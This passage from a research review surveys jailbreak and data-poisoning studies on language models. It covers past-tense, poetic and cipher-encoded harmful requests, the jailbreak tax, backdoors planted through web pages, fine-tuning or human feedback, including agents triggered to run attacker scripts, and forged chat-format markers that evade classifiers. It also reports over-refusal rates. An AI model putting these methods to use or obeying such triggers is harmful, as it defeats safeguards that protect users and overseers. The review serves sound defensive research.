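OpenAI's o1 models were also vulnerable to past-tense requests, even though they write out a chain of reasoning before they answer and OpenAI trained that reasoning on its usage policies. The summaries of the reasoning often included a note that the request might be harmful, but the models then answered because the question was about history. Their answers tended to be less specific than those of the other models, and some would have been of little use to an attacker. OpenAI's input filters, which are separate from the models, were also less effective against the past tense. They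 blocked an average of 78% of present-tense requests but only 27% of past-tense ones.

### Poems

Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, tested verse on 25 models from nine developers. They first wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each a short scene that ends with one explicit instruction. The paper's harmless sample describes a baker's oven, then asks how to make a layer cake. They sent each poem to each model once, and 62% of the answers were harmful. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a harmful answer to all 20, GPT-5 to two and GPT-5 nano to none. With so few poems, one answer changes a model's rate by five percentage points. The team also doesn't report how the models answered the same 20 requests in prose.

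A larger test made that comparison with 1,200 harmful prompts from AILuminate, a public benchmark with 12 categories of harm. DeepSeek-R1 turned the prompts into verse, using five of the handwritten poems as style examples, and the team sent the original and verse versions to every model.

| Developer | Harmful answers to prose | Harmful answers to verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 10% | 72% |
| Mistral AI | 22% | 71% |
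| Google | 9% | 66% |
| Qwen | 6% | 62% |
| Moonshot AI | 6% | 52% |
| Meta | 8% | 47% |
| xAI | 12% | 35% |
| OpenAI | 2% | 9% |
| Anthropic | 2% | 5% |
| All 25 models | 8% | 43% |

Three open models judged the answers by majority vote, and their verdicts agreed well with human labels on a sample of 600. All three were also among the 25 models tested, and one had written the verse. The judges were told to count any willing engagement with a harmful request as unsafe, so the rates probably include answers that would help nobody. Bisconti and colleagues call their figures a likely lower bound, which is hard to reconcile with their remark that model judges tend to overcount harmful answers. Still, the same judges scored both prose and verse, so the judging is unlikely to explain the rise from 8% for prose to 43% for verse.

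Verse raised the rate of harmful answers in all 12 topic categories but not in every model, so the "universal" in the title is right only for topics. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers to 0.6% of verse prompts and 2.3% of prose prompts. Within a model family, smaller models also tended to resist better. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 6.1% of verse prompts, GPT-5 mini to 3.7% and GPT-5 nano to 1.5%. The researchers suggest that a small model may fail to understand a request made through metaphor, much as GPT-4 failed with Hmong, but they haven't tested this.

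In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) looked for the feature of poems that leads a model to give harmful answers. They tested one open model, Qwen3-14B, which gave harmful answers to 10% of the prose prompts and 47% of the poems. They took 30 pairs of prompts and removed features such as rhyme, metre or imagery from the poems, or added them to the prose. No single feature was decisive. Removing rhyme from the poems changed 5 harmful answers to refusals, and adding it to the prose changed 7 refusals to harmful answers, but the new words needed to make the lines rhyme had caused those 7 changes. The only change of vocabulary that consistently affected the model's behaviour was putting the openly harmful terms back into the poems and taking them out of the prose.

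They also recorded the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. A simple classifier using these weights distinguished poems from prose with 98.5% accuracy, but it correctly predicted whether an answer would be harmful only about two thirds of the time. The model's attention therefore reflects whether a text is a poem, but this has little to do with whether the model refuses. The team examined only attention, in a single model with its reasoning mode off, so the cause may lie in parts of the network they didn't measure.

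Together with the past-tense results, this suggests that refusal depends heavily on particular words. Similarly, when Li and colleagues broke words into fragments, breaking up the harmful words mattered most. A poem can avoid those words by calling the dangerous object something else.

The poetry study tested models from 2025 or earlier, so it doesn't show how well later models refuse. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025), a Portuguese-language follow-up, notes that the original study had not yet been peer-reviewed.

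### Ciphers that a model learns from the prompt

An attacker can also invent a cipher that appears nowhere in the training data. A team from Tencent had concluded that ciphers absent from pretraining fail, and a 2024 attack by researchers at Berkeley and MIT first had to train the model on encrypted examples through a company's fine-tuning service. Rivasseau (2026), in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, tested whether newer models could learn a cipher from the prompt alone. He explained a letter substitution to each model, added harmless practice examples where the model needed them, and sent a harmful request in the cipher.

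| Model | Attack | Success rate over five samples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | cipher | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | cipher | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | cipher | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | cipher | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | cipher and a known multi-turn jailbreak | 100% |

Five samples can show that an attack is possible but give only a rough idea of how often it works. The answers also varied in quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave little detail and often broke off, and most models made spelling mistakes in the cipher, which would spoil an answer that has to be exact, such as computer code. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 produced only gibberish or vague text. Wei and colleagues had seen the same pattern with Base64, which GPT-4 could read but GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't.

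When the cipher changed only a few letters, models usually still refused. Rivasseau hypothesizes that a moderately difficult cipher takes the model outside its safety training but still lets it follow instructions, and that a cipher beyond its abilities produces nonsense. If so, each more capable generation of models can use ciphers that the last one couldn't, and needs safety training that works in them. The experiments fit this hypothesis but don't test it directly.

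These results all come from models with their reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, the models first decoded the request into plain English, and their safety training then took effect. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, returns an error when a user tries to switch reasoning off, so Rivasseau expects the current attack to fail on it. A safety classifier that can't decode the cipher could still fail to flag the exchange.

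### The jailbreak tax

A model that complies may still give a worse answer than it would have given to a plain question. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax. Nikolić and colleagues, who introduced the measure in 2025, found losses from near zero to over 90% across eight attacks on older models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, repeated the measurement at Anthropic on five Claude models. They define the tax as

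relative loss = 1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak / accuracy without it)

The researchers used 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them with ciphers, and took most from Anthropic's bug bounty and from expert testers. To measure ability rather than refusal, they asked harmless multiple-choice questions from five science benchmarks. They put each question in ten different ways, such as asking the model to decode the text first, and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. The table gives accuracy without a jailbreak and average accuracy with one, for the weakest model and for the strongest at its maximum reasoning effort. The losses are calculated from those figures.

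| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5: without → with | Loss | Opus 4.6: without → with | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 64.6% → 39.1% | 39% | 92.4% → 87.3% | 6% |
| WMDP Bio | 82.2% → 55.1% | 33% | 89.9% → 87.8% | 2% |
| VCT Text | 47.9% → 32.7% | 32% | 71.9% → 67.4% | 6% |
| ProtocolQA | 53.7% → 37.5% | 30% | 66.7% → 66.7% | 0% |
| CloningScenarios | 57.6% → 39.7% | 31% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 25% |

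The average loss of accuracy is 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6. Nearly two thirds of the loss for Opus comes from CloningScenarios, a set of long, multi-step laboratory problems, and without it the average would be about 3.5%. Encoding makes these long questions much longer, with the median jailbreak adding almost 16,000 tokens, compared with 1,300 to 2,200 on the other benchmarks. Across all the benchmarks, jailbreaks that added more tokens generally reduced accuracy more, while the strangeness of the text made no clear difference.

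Stronger models lose less mainly because they are better at decoding. Zhu and colleagues checked transcripts from three of the models and found that Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. When a model decoded the question, it tended to answer correctly.

These averages include many jailbreaks that would fail in practice. When the team tested the 28 jailbreaks on 25 harmful biology prompts, most no longer got past Anthropic's classifiers. The complex ciphers that did evade the classifier, on 52% to 92% of the prompts, reduced the model's accuracy by roughly a third. An automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking leaves the question readable and searches for a string of text to put in front of it. It evaded the classifier on 92% to 100% of the prompts and reduced accuracy by less than 5%.

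The tax may be larger on longer work. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training did biology research tasks with tools and helper agents, and nine jailbreaks lowered its score by 40% on average. But the model repeatedly reverted to plain text when it should have stayed in cipher, and the jailbreaks came from a different setting, so a better-adapted attack might lower the score less. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on the tax when they argue that a model is safe. Their evidence supports this for strong models answering single questions, but it comes from one company's models and assumes that harmless questions are a fair substitute for harmful ones.

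### Whether wider safety data cures the problem

If a model fails because its safety data lack a form of text, the obvious repair is to add that form, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion did with GPT-3.5 Turbo. They rewrote 50 of their 100 harmful requests in the past tense, which produced 394 versions, and paired each version with a refusal. They retrained the model on these pairs mixed with different amounts of ordinary conversation. They then attacked it with the other 50 requests and counted how many of 100 harmless requests on similar topics it refused.

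| Refusal examples in the training mix | Past-tense attack success rate | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The repair worked on requests that weren't in the training data, so the model had learned more than a list of sentences to refuse. But the versions that almost stopped the attack refused at least a fifth of the harmless requests. Li and colleagues had the same problem when they trained models on fragmented words. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect more data to improve the trade-off. Their 2% mix did better on both measures than Llama-3 8B, which had an attack success rate of 27% and refused 19% of the harmless requests.

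Other results from the same paper suggest that repairs leave new gaps. Optimized gibberish strings made for another model succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to the newer GPT-4o. The past-tense attack, scored by the same judge, succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% to GPT-4o. OpenAI had apparently dealt with the known attack without making the model safer against one not yet published. Yong and colleagues saw something similar in 2023, when GPT-4 refused nearly every request in Base64 but answered half of those in Zulu.

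The disagreement is about how far safety training generalizes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that a model represents the same idea similarly in different languages but differently in different tenses. They cite Dang and colleagues, who found that preference training in English carries over to other languages. This explanation doesn't easily fit GPT-4's failures in Zulu, unless training carries over only to languages the model knows well. It is also hard to reconcile with the finding in *PAST2HARM* that changing only the verbs is much less effective than a full rewrite.

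The best evidence that safety training can generalize comes from the poetry study, where models from OpenAI and Anthropic resisted harmful requests written as poems far better than the other models did. But neither company's training data are public, so their models may have been trained on examples of such poems. To settle the question, researchers would need to train a model to refuse harmful requests in several forms and then test it on a form they had left out. Andriushchenko and Flammarion report results for their retrained models only on direct and past-tense requests.

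Ciphers are the hardest of these weaknesses to fix with more training data. The English alphabet alone allows 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, letter substitutions, so no developer could train on them all. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest checking outputs instead, since recognizing a harmful answer should be easier than foreseeing every harmful request. That would help with poems and the past tense, where the answer is in plain language, but not with an encrypted answer. For ciphers, Rivasseau proposes a classifier that detects any hidden communication, harmful or not, and reasoning that users can't switch off. Reasoning is a good defence when a request is hard to understand, but it helped less with the past-tense requests, which the o1 models understood and often answered anyway.

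How often broader coverage causes wrong refusals also depends on where a developer adds it. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often several recent models wrongly refuse. The models refused less than 3% of the requests in older sets of harmless requests, but between 15% and 45% of those in FalseReject, a newer and harder set. On OR-Bench-Hard, another difficult set, a classifier blocked 17.4% of the requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%. Nearly three quarters of those mistakes came from the classifier, which Anthropic could adjust without retraining the model.

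## Documents planted in the training data

The safety data left out Zulu and broken words by accident, but an attacker can also create a weakness on purpose by poisoning the training data. The most useful result for a jailbreaker is a backdoor, a misbehaviour that the model learns in training but shows only when a trigger appears in the input.

In the detective-novel example, an attacker might publish hundreds of web pages on which people ask for the ending of a novel, add the made-up word "florbit", and get the murderer's name in reply. A model trained on those pages could give the ending to anyone who included "florbit" and withhold it from everyone else. The developer's tests could miss this because no tester would think of typing the word.

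### Where poison can enter

The public web is the easiest place to plant text. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do it. Some datasets are lists of web addresses rather than copies of pages, so an attacker can buy some of the addresses and change what later downloads collect. An attacker can also edit Wikipedia. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites Carlini and colleagues' estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training dataset.

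Most training text comes from less closely watched parts of the web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on somebody else's page would end up in a training dataset. They multiplied three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

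Graf and colleagues found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced the comments in their own copies with planted questions and answers. The extraction program kept 71.9% of these, and 5.5% of the pages then passed filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the dataset would have to post on roughly 190,000. They think automated posting makes this feasible. The true number is probably higher, because they counted every page with comments as open to the attacker and ignored moderators and spam filters. Advertisements don't work, because the plain text that crawlers save leaves out their content.

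Poisoned data can also enter after pretraining. Developers often buy fine-tuning examples from contractors, and a dishonest contractor could add poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues note, however, that few researchers have studied how practical this is. Some companies let customers fine-tune a private copy of a model on their own examples.

Attackers can also poison human feedback. Developers often use people's comparisons of answers to train a reward model, which predicts people's preferences and guides the chat model's training. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr poisoned these comparisons so that a trigger phrase would make the finished model comply with harmful requests. This was an early demonstration of a planted universal jailbreak. The attacker needs access to the feedback, which someone who can only post on the web doesn't have.

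### Why 250 documents can be enough

Earlier studies assumed the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so the attacker would need more poisoned documents to reach the same percentage, which seems to make the attack impractical. Souly and colleagues, a team that included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, tested whether the number of documents matters more than the percentage.

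The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using training compute efficiently. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

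Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The backdoor was supposed to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. To measure it, the researchers had the models continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results. If a model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

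perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A text in which every token had a probability of 1 in 200 has a perplexity of 200. Gibberish is hard to predict, so its perplexity is high. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, the attack raised perplexity by more than 200 in every size of model by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

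The poisoned documents had 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. For a model with P parameters, their share of the training text is

share = 420,000 / (20 × P)

The table compares this with the number of documents of the same length that would make up 0.1% of the text.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
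| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 154,800 |

In the experiment, 250 planted documents worked on both the smallest and the largest model. If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of the training data, the largest model would have required 22 times as many documents as the smallest. Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because larger models are trained on larger crawls, which include more pages where an attacker can post. Leading commercial models have far more than 13 billion parameters, so applying the result to them is an extrapolation.

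A second experiment used a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. The team resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and poisoned between 0.1% and 5% of the examples. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. The model rarely switched language when given a similar but incorrect trigger.

### Why this doesn't yet show a planted jailbreak

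Writing gibberish or German isn't a jailbreak. Souly and colleagues chose these behaviours because they could measure them during pretraining. A backdoor for harmful compliance can usually be measured only after further training, because a base model hasn't learned to refuse and may answer a harmful request with or without the trigger. The researchers would first have to teach the model to refuse, then check whether the trigger undoes the refusal.

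In a fine-tuning experiment, the researchers trained the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern. The fine-tuned Llama still refused when the trigger was absent or slightly wrong. But the attacker must control part of the data that teaches the model to refuse, which takes far more access than posting comments.

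The study leaves open whether 250 web pages could plant a jailbreak. The team didn't put their poisoned base models through safety training, and they say they did not demonstrate a successful attack from start to finish. A model might also need more examples to learn a complex behaviour than to learn to output gibberish.

### Whether backdoors survive later training

Further training on clean text can weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining without poisoned data, the language-switching backdoor slowly faded. The speed varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data earlier, but they had only three cases and drew no general rule from them.

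In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested whether backdoors from pretraining last through chat and safety training, poisoning 0.1% of the data. According to Souly and colleagues, a gibberish backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization in models with up to 7 billion parameters. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) list jailbreaking among the behaviours that Zhang's team planted and say these effects can survive later training. But Souly and colleagues mention only the gibberish backdoor as persisting, and they call the evidence so far inconclusive. They also discuss a 2024 study in which Hubinger and colleagues inserted backdoors after pretraining. Those backdoors survived safety training and were harder to remove from larger models.

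Godey, Antoun and colleagues (*Gaperon*, 2025) released French and English models that they had openly poisoned with harmless backdoors, so other researchers can study this kind of poisoning. One sequence of three Latin words switches the output from English to French, and another switches it to German. The team put 25,600 examples of each trigger into the training text and showed each example to the model once. They tested the triggers on 1,000 new documents.

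| Model | Switched to French | Switched to German |
|---|---|---|
| Gaperon-1.5B | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| Gaperon-8B | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| Gaperon-24B | 99.3% | 99.0% |

These models trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens, while the rule of 20 tokens per parameter would give the smallest one only 30 billion. Planted examples can therefore work even in the very long training runs that developers now use. But the experiment tested only one dose, 25,600 examples, which is about a hundred times as many as 250, so it can't show how few would have been enough. Godey and colleagues also don't report whether the triggers still work after safety training.

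The most complete test so far is on agents, models that take actions such as running commands on a computer. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the text poisoned. They then turned the models into command-line agents using only clean data, through SFT, DPO on safety preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's web address.

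The researchers compared two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could occur on that company's computers without the attacker doing anything. They also compared two kinds of planted text, called demonstrations and declarations. Demonstrations were imitation chats in which the assistant responds to the trigger with the malicious command. Declarations were ordinary documents, such as a note about a software change, that state the link between trigger and command as a fact.

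The researchers ran the agent 32 times on each test prompt and counted the prompt as a success if the agent issued the command at least once. The table shows the results for declarations after all the clean training.

| Parameters | File-path trigger | Rare-character trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Allowing 32 tries raises these figures. A success rate of 92.7% over 32 tries implies an average of at least 8% on a single try, and 10.5% implies at least 0.3%. Even these lower rates are dangerous in an agent that runs thousands of times. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the file-path trigger's success rate stayed between 91% and 93% through all three stages of clean training. Poisoned models almost never issued the command without the trigger, and unpoisoned models never issued it.

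Demonstrations were much weaker, reaching only 3.2% with the file-path trigger on the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean chats overwrite a planted habit of responding, but a planted "fact" remains because nothing in the clean data contradicts it. This may also matter for jailbreaks, because the clean data included safety preferences but nothing about a company's file paths. A planted jailbreak would have to survive training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, and Hu's team didn't test that.

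The dose was also large, since 0.1% came to about 500,000 documents. If each had only Graf's 0.13% chance of getting into the dataset, an attacker would have to post on nearly 400 million pages. Hu and colleagues tried smaller doses with the rare-character trigger on their largest model. With 2,500 documents, the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts, and with 50,000 documents it did so on 0.8%. They did only one training run at each dose, so the higher rate at the smaller dose is probably due to chance. These results show that a trace of the backdoor can survive at low doses, but nobody has shown that a few hundred documents can plant a reliable backdoor that lasts through all the later training.

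Larger models were more vulnerable in this study, but Graf and colleagues found the opposite after chat training. They planted comments that favoured one company over a competitor, with no trigger, in the training data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After SFT, about 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model and under 15% in the 709-million-parameter model. The trigger might explain the difference between the studies, since ordinary chat data can shift a general preference but rarely contain the trigger. The models also differed in size and later training, so neither study establishes how poisoned pretraining data would affect the largest commercial models.

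### Jailbreak-tuning

A customer of a fine-tuning service can poison a model much more directly. The customer uploads examples, a moderation system is supposed to reject any harmful ones, and the company trains a private copy of its model on the rest. In jailbreak-tuning, the customer hides a few harmful examples among thousands of harmless ones and adds the same jailbreak text to each harmful request. The copy then complies with harmful requests that include that text. Other users' copies don't change, so the danger is misuse by the customer.

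*Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, using datasets of 5,000 examples, at most 2% of them harmful. When GPT-4o had not been fine-tuned, the jailbreak texts got past its refusals at most 6% of the time. OpenAI's checks blocked copies of GPT-4o tuned on harmful examples without the jailbreak text, but allowed copies tuned on harmful examples that included it. *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone* (2024), the researchers' summary of the work, reports that refusal rates fell as low as 3.6%.

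On GPT-4, jailbreak-tuning lowered the refusal rate by 40 to 60 percentage points more than tuning on the same harmful examples without the jailbreak text. When the test requests left out that text, the jailbreak-tuned model mostly refused again. The text therefore works partly as a backdoor trigger, which may also explain why the moderation system missed it. A trigger that wasn't a jailbreak had a weaker effect than jailbreak-tuning but a stronger one than ordinary tuning, so the content of the text seems to matter as well.

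In *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), Murphy, Bowen and colleagues extended the attack to fine-tuning services for models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. A typical job cost about $50 and took 1.5 to 4 hours. They scored answers from 0 to 1 for willingness, detail and persuasiveness. Jailbreaks that exploit competing objectives, for example by stressing that the assistant must be helpful, came close to the maximum score on every model. Ciphers and rare languages tended to lower answer quality.

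Even harmless style instructions could work as triggers. GPT-4o scored about 0.35 after tuning on plain harmful examples and 0.7 or more when those examples also asked for a certain style. In tests on two open 8-billion-parameter models, as few as 10 harmful examples among 5,000 could remove nearly all refusals.

These scores don't show whether the harmful answers were correct. Three of the four OpenAI models tested on general knowledge did about as well after jailbreak-tuning as before, which suggests that the attack left their abilities intact. All the models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about the checks that fine-tuning services use today.

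Bowen and colleagues also tested whether larger models learn harmful behaviour more readily. They fine-tuned 23 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on three poisoned datasets. After five passes through the data, larger models had learned significantly more from harmful answers (p = 0.001) and from politically biased articles (p = 0.022). The third dataset was the closest to a planted jailbreak, since it taught a backdoor for writing insecure code in a certain year. Larger models tended to learn more from it too, but the trend wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.129).

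They measured how much each model learned from the same data, though they describe the result as larger models learning harmful behaviour from less data. Apart from the clean control, the smallest dose they tested was 25 harmful examples out of 5,000. Larger models may learn more from each example, or safety training may be easier to remove from them. The trend was reversed in the Gemma 2 family, possibly because the smallest version was unusually vulnerable.

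### DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5-Max

Two claims about planted text in early 2025 involved Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker who publishes jailbreaks for many models on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) claim that this collection entered the training data of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They report that a prompt mentioning Pliny and his jailbreaks got R1 to drop its restrictions while it had no internet access. They conclude that R1 had learned the jailbreak in training, and they call it a real-world case of data poisoning.

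The evidence is weak. A crawl could easily have picked up a public GitHub collection, but Figueroa and Pliny show no training data from DeepSeek that contains it. They also give no success rate or comparison with other prompts. R1's response might have drawn on news and social media posts about Pliny, or the prompt might have worked as ordinary role play. Sending the same prompt with an invented name would be a simple control. Comparing two models, one trained with the collection and one without, would be a stronger test. Pliny also had a stake in the claim because it concerned the influence of his own work.

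The Qwen 2.5-Max case involved a different mechanism. According to The Stack, a technology news site, Pliny claimed that an 11-word prompt made Alibaba's model use its search tool, find text he had put online months before, and produce obscene song lyrics. Some observers called this training-data poisoning, but Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks classed it as indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while answering. The planted text was part of the model's input and didn't have to change its weights, so switching off search or deleting the page would stop the attack. The effect of poisoned training data would remain in the weights.

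The evidence for the Qwen case is also weak, since it rests on Pliny's claim and on commenters who said they had repeated the trick. But the mechanism is much more plausible, because the model only had to find the text and follow it. Neither case shows that a public jailbreak collection has given a commercial model a backdoor.

### Defences and their limits

Filtering the training data is the most direct defence, but the filter has to be nearly perfect. If 250 poisoned documents are enough and a filter removes 99% of them, the attacker has to plant 25,000, which may still be possible. Current quality filters aren't designed to detect poison. In Graf's test, 5.5% of the pages with planted comments passed the filter, compared with 7.2% of the same kind of pages with their original comments. Hu's declarations are even harder to detect, because they read like ordinary technical documents.

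Poisoned fine-tuning data may contain no harmful answers, in which case a filter that looks for them would find nothing to remove. Tan and colleagues added a trigger word to harmful requests and paired them only with the answer "Sure". With about 50 such examples in the fine-tuning data, Llama models often responded "Sure" to new harmful requests containing the trigger and then gave a harmful answer, at rates of up to about 80%. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually responded with only "Sure".

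*Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes a defence in which another model rewrites each training document to remove odd strings while keeping the meaning. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed planted gibberish and repeated instructions but kept about two thirds of planted claims about the world. Rewriting may therefore remove backdoors that depend on strange text but leave those stated as facts.

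Developers can also record each document's provenance, or where it came from, and give less weight to anonymous web text. This makes poison harder to plant and easier to trace, but it sacrifices some useful text, and an attacker can still edit a trusted source such as Wikipedia. Tracing the poison after training doesn't remove what the model has learned, and Graf and colleagues warn that the developer may have to retrain the model from scratch.

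Souly and colleagues recommend more work on detecting backdoors in finished models. Ordinary tests are little help, since Hu's poisoned models scored within one percentage point of the clean ones on general ability. A tester could search for the trigger, but a list of only 10,000 Latin words gives a trillion three-word sequences. Near misses would do little to narrow the search, because in Souly's experiments a slightly wrong trigger usually had no effect.

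Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to monitor what an agent does. A company can run the agent in an isolated environment and require a person to approve risky commands. These measures work even if nobody knows the trigger. For a planted jailbreak, the closest equivalent is a safety classifier that checks the model's answers, which works only if nobody has poisoned the classifier's training data too.

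Fine-tuning services are harder to protect because the attacker chooses the examples and knows the trigger. A company can test each fine-tuned copy before releasing it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but a copy that misbehaves only when the trigger is present may pass. Murphy and colleagues have no solution and say that none of the proposed safeguards has proved robust to fine-tuning. They advise companies to test, before offering a model for fine-tuning, how much harm it could do with all its safeguards removed.

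## Forged speaker markers in the chat format

An attacker can forge the markers that show a model who is speaking by putting them in a message or a web page that the model reads, without waiting for a developer to train on planted documents. Developers train chat models to rank instructions by their source, with the operator's above the user's and the user's above anything in a web page or other tool output. Researchers call this ranking the instruction hierarchy, and a model can only follow it if it identifies each source correctly.

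### How a conversation becomes one stream of tokens

Suppose an invented chat format opens every message with the marker =turn= and the speaker's name, and closes it with =end=. An operator has told the assistant to keep endings secret, and a user asks about the murderer. The server joins everything into one line:

=turn= operator Keep endings secret. =end= =turn= user Who is the murderer? =end= =turn= assistant

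The last marker and name cue the model to write the assistant's answer. The model has no separate channel for each speaker, so it has to infer from the markers who wrote what.

Developers usually make forgery harder by giving each marker a special token, a single vocabulary entry that ordinary text isn't supposed to produce. The table uses invented token numbers to show what the model receives for the characters "=turn=".

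| Source of the characters | Tokens |
|---|---|
| The server's own template | 9001 |
| A user's message, on a server that converts markers wherever they appear | 9001 |
| A user's message, on a server that treats it all as ordinary text | 28, 417, 28 |

If the server converts marker text into special tokens wherever it appears, including in user messages, a forged marker is identical to a real one, and the flaw is in the serving software. If the server instead encodes user messages as ordinary text, the forged marker becomes different tokens from a real one. A model that still treats it as the start of a new turn has learned to respond to text that only resembles a marker as if it were real.

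### Users who can type real markers

In *MetaBreak*, Zhu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) attacked chatbots on Poe and HuggingChat, two websites that host open-weight models. These models' chat formats are public, and a test with one model suggested that neither site removed special tokens from users' messages.

MetaBreak combines four techniques. It forges an assistant's turn inside the user's message, so the model continues as if it had already agreed. The server wraps the message in its own markers, which break up the forged conversation. The attack therefore includes a few examples that teach the model to ignore those markers. To get past safety classifiers, it inserts special tokens into sensitive phrases in a way that leaves them understandable to the chat model. If the server deletes special tokens, the attacker replaces each one with an ordinary token that has a similar embedding.

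The table compares MetaBreak with plain requests and with PAP, an older attack that rewords requests persuasively.

| Model | Plain request | PAP | MetaBreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 14% | 54% | 94% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38% | 56% | 72% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 21% | 63% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 14% | 39% | 48% |
| Phi-4 | 21% | 43% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 68% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24% | 38% | 59% |
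| Average | 22% | 52% | 60% |

The chat formats of GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 aren't public, so the researchers tested these models without forging tokens. They used the models' APIs, which accept a conversation already divided by speaker and add the markers automatically. An attacker can therefore control where the markers go without knowing what they are.

Many of the successes were fairly mild. The test set covers 44 categories, and MetaBreak had its clearest advantages in areas such as false advertising and legal advice, where a success might be a draft lease. The researchers also checked 25 of the judge's "successful" verdicts for each attack and rejected four for MetaBreak and ten for PAP, so MetaBreak's real lead may be larger than the table shows.

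In laboratory tests on four open models, MetaBreak succeeded on about 62% of requests. The success rate fell to 29% when the researchers replaced the special tokens with random ordinary ones, so the wording alone accounts for less than half of it. Deleting the special tokens lowered the rate to 26%, but replacing them with the closest ordinary tokens restored it to about the original level.

The safety classifier Llama-Guard-3, which stopped most of the attacks with broken words in Li and colleagues' tests, flagged 80% of MetaBreak's prompts at first. It flagged only 19% after the attack used special tokens to break up sensitive phrases.

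### How much a real marker adds
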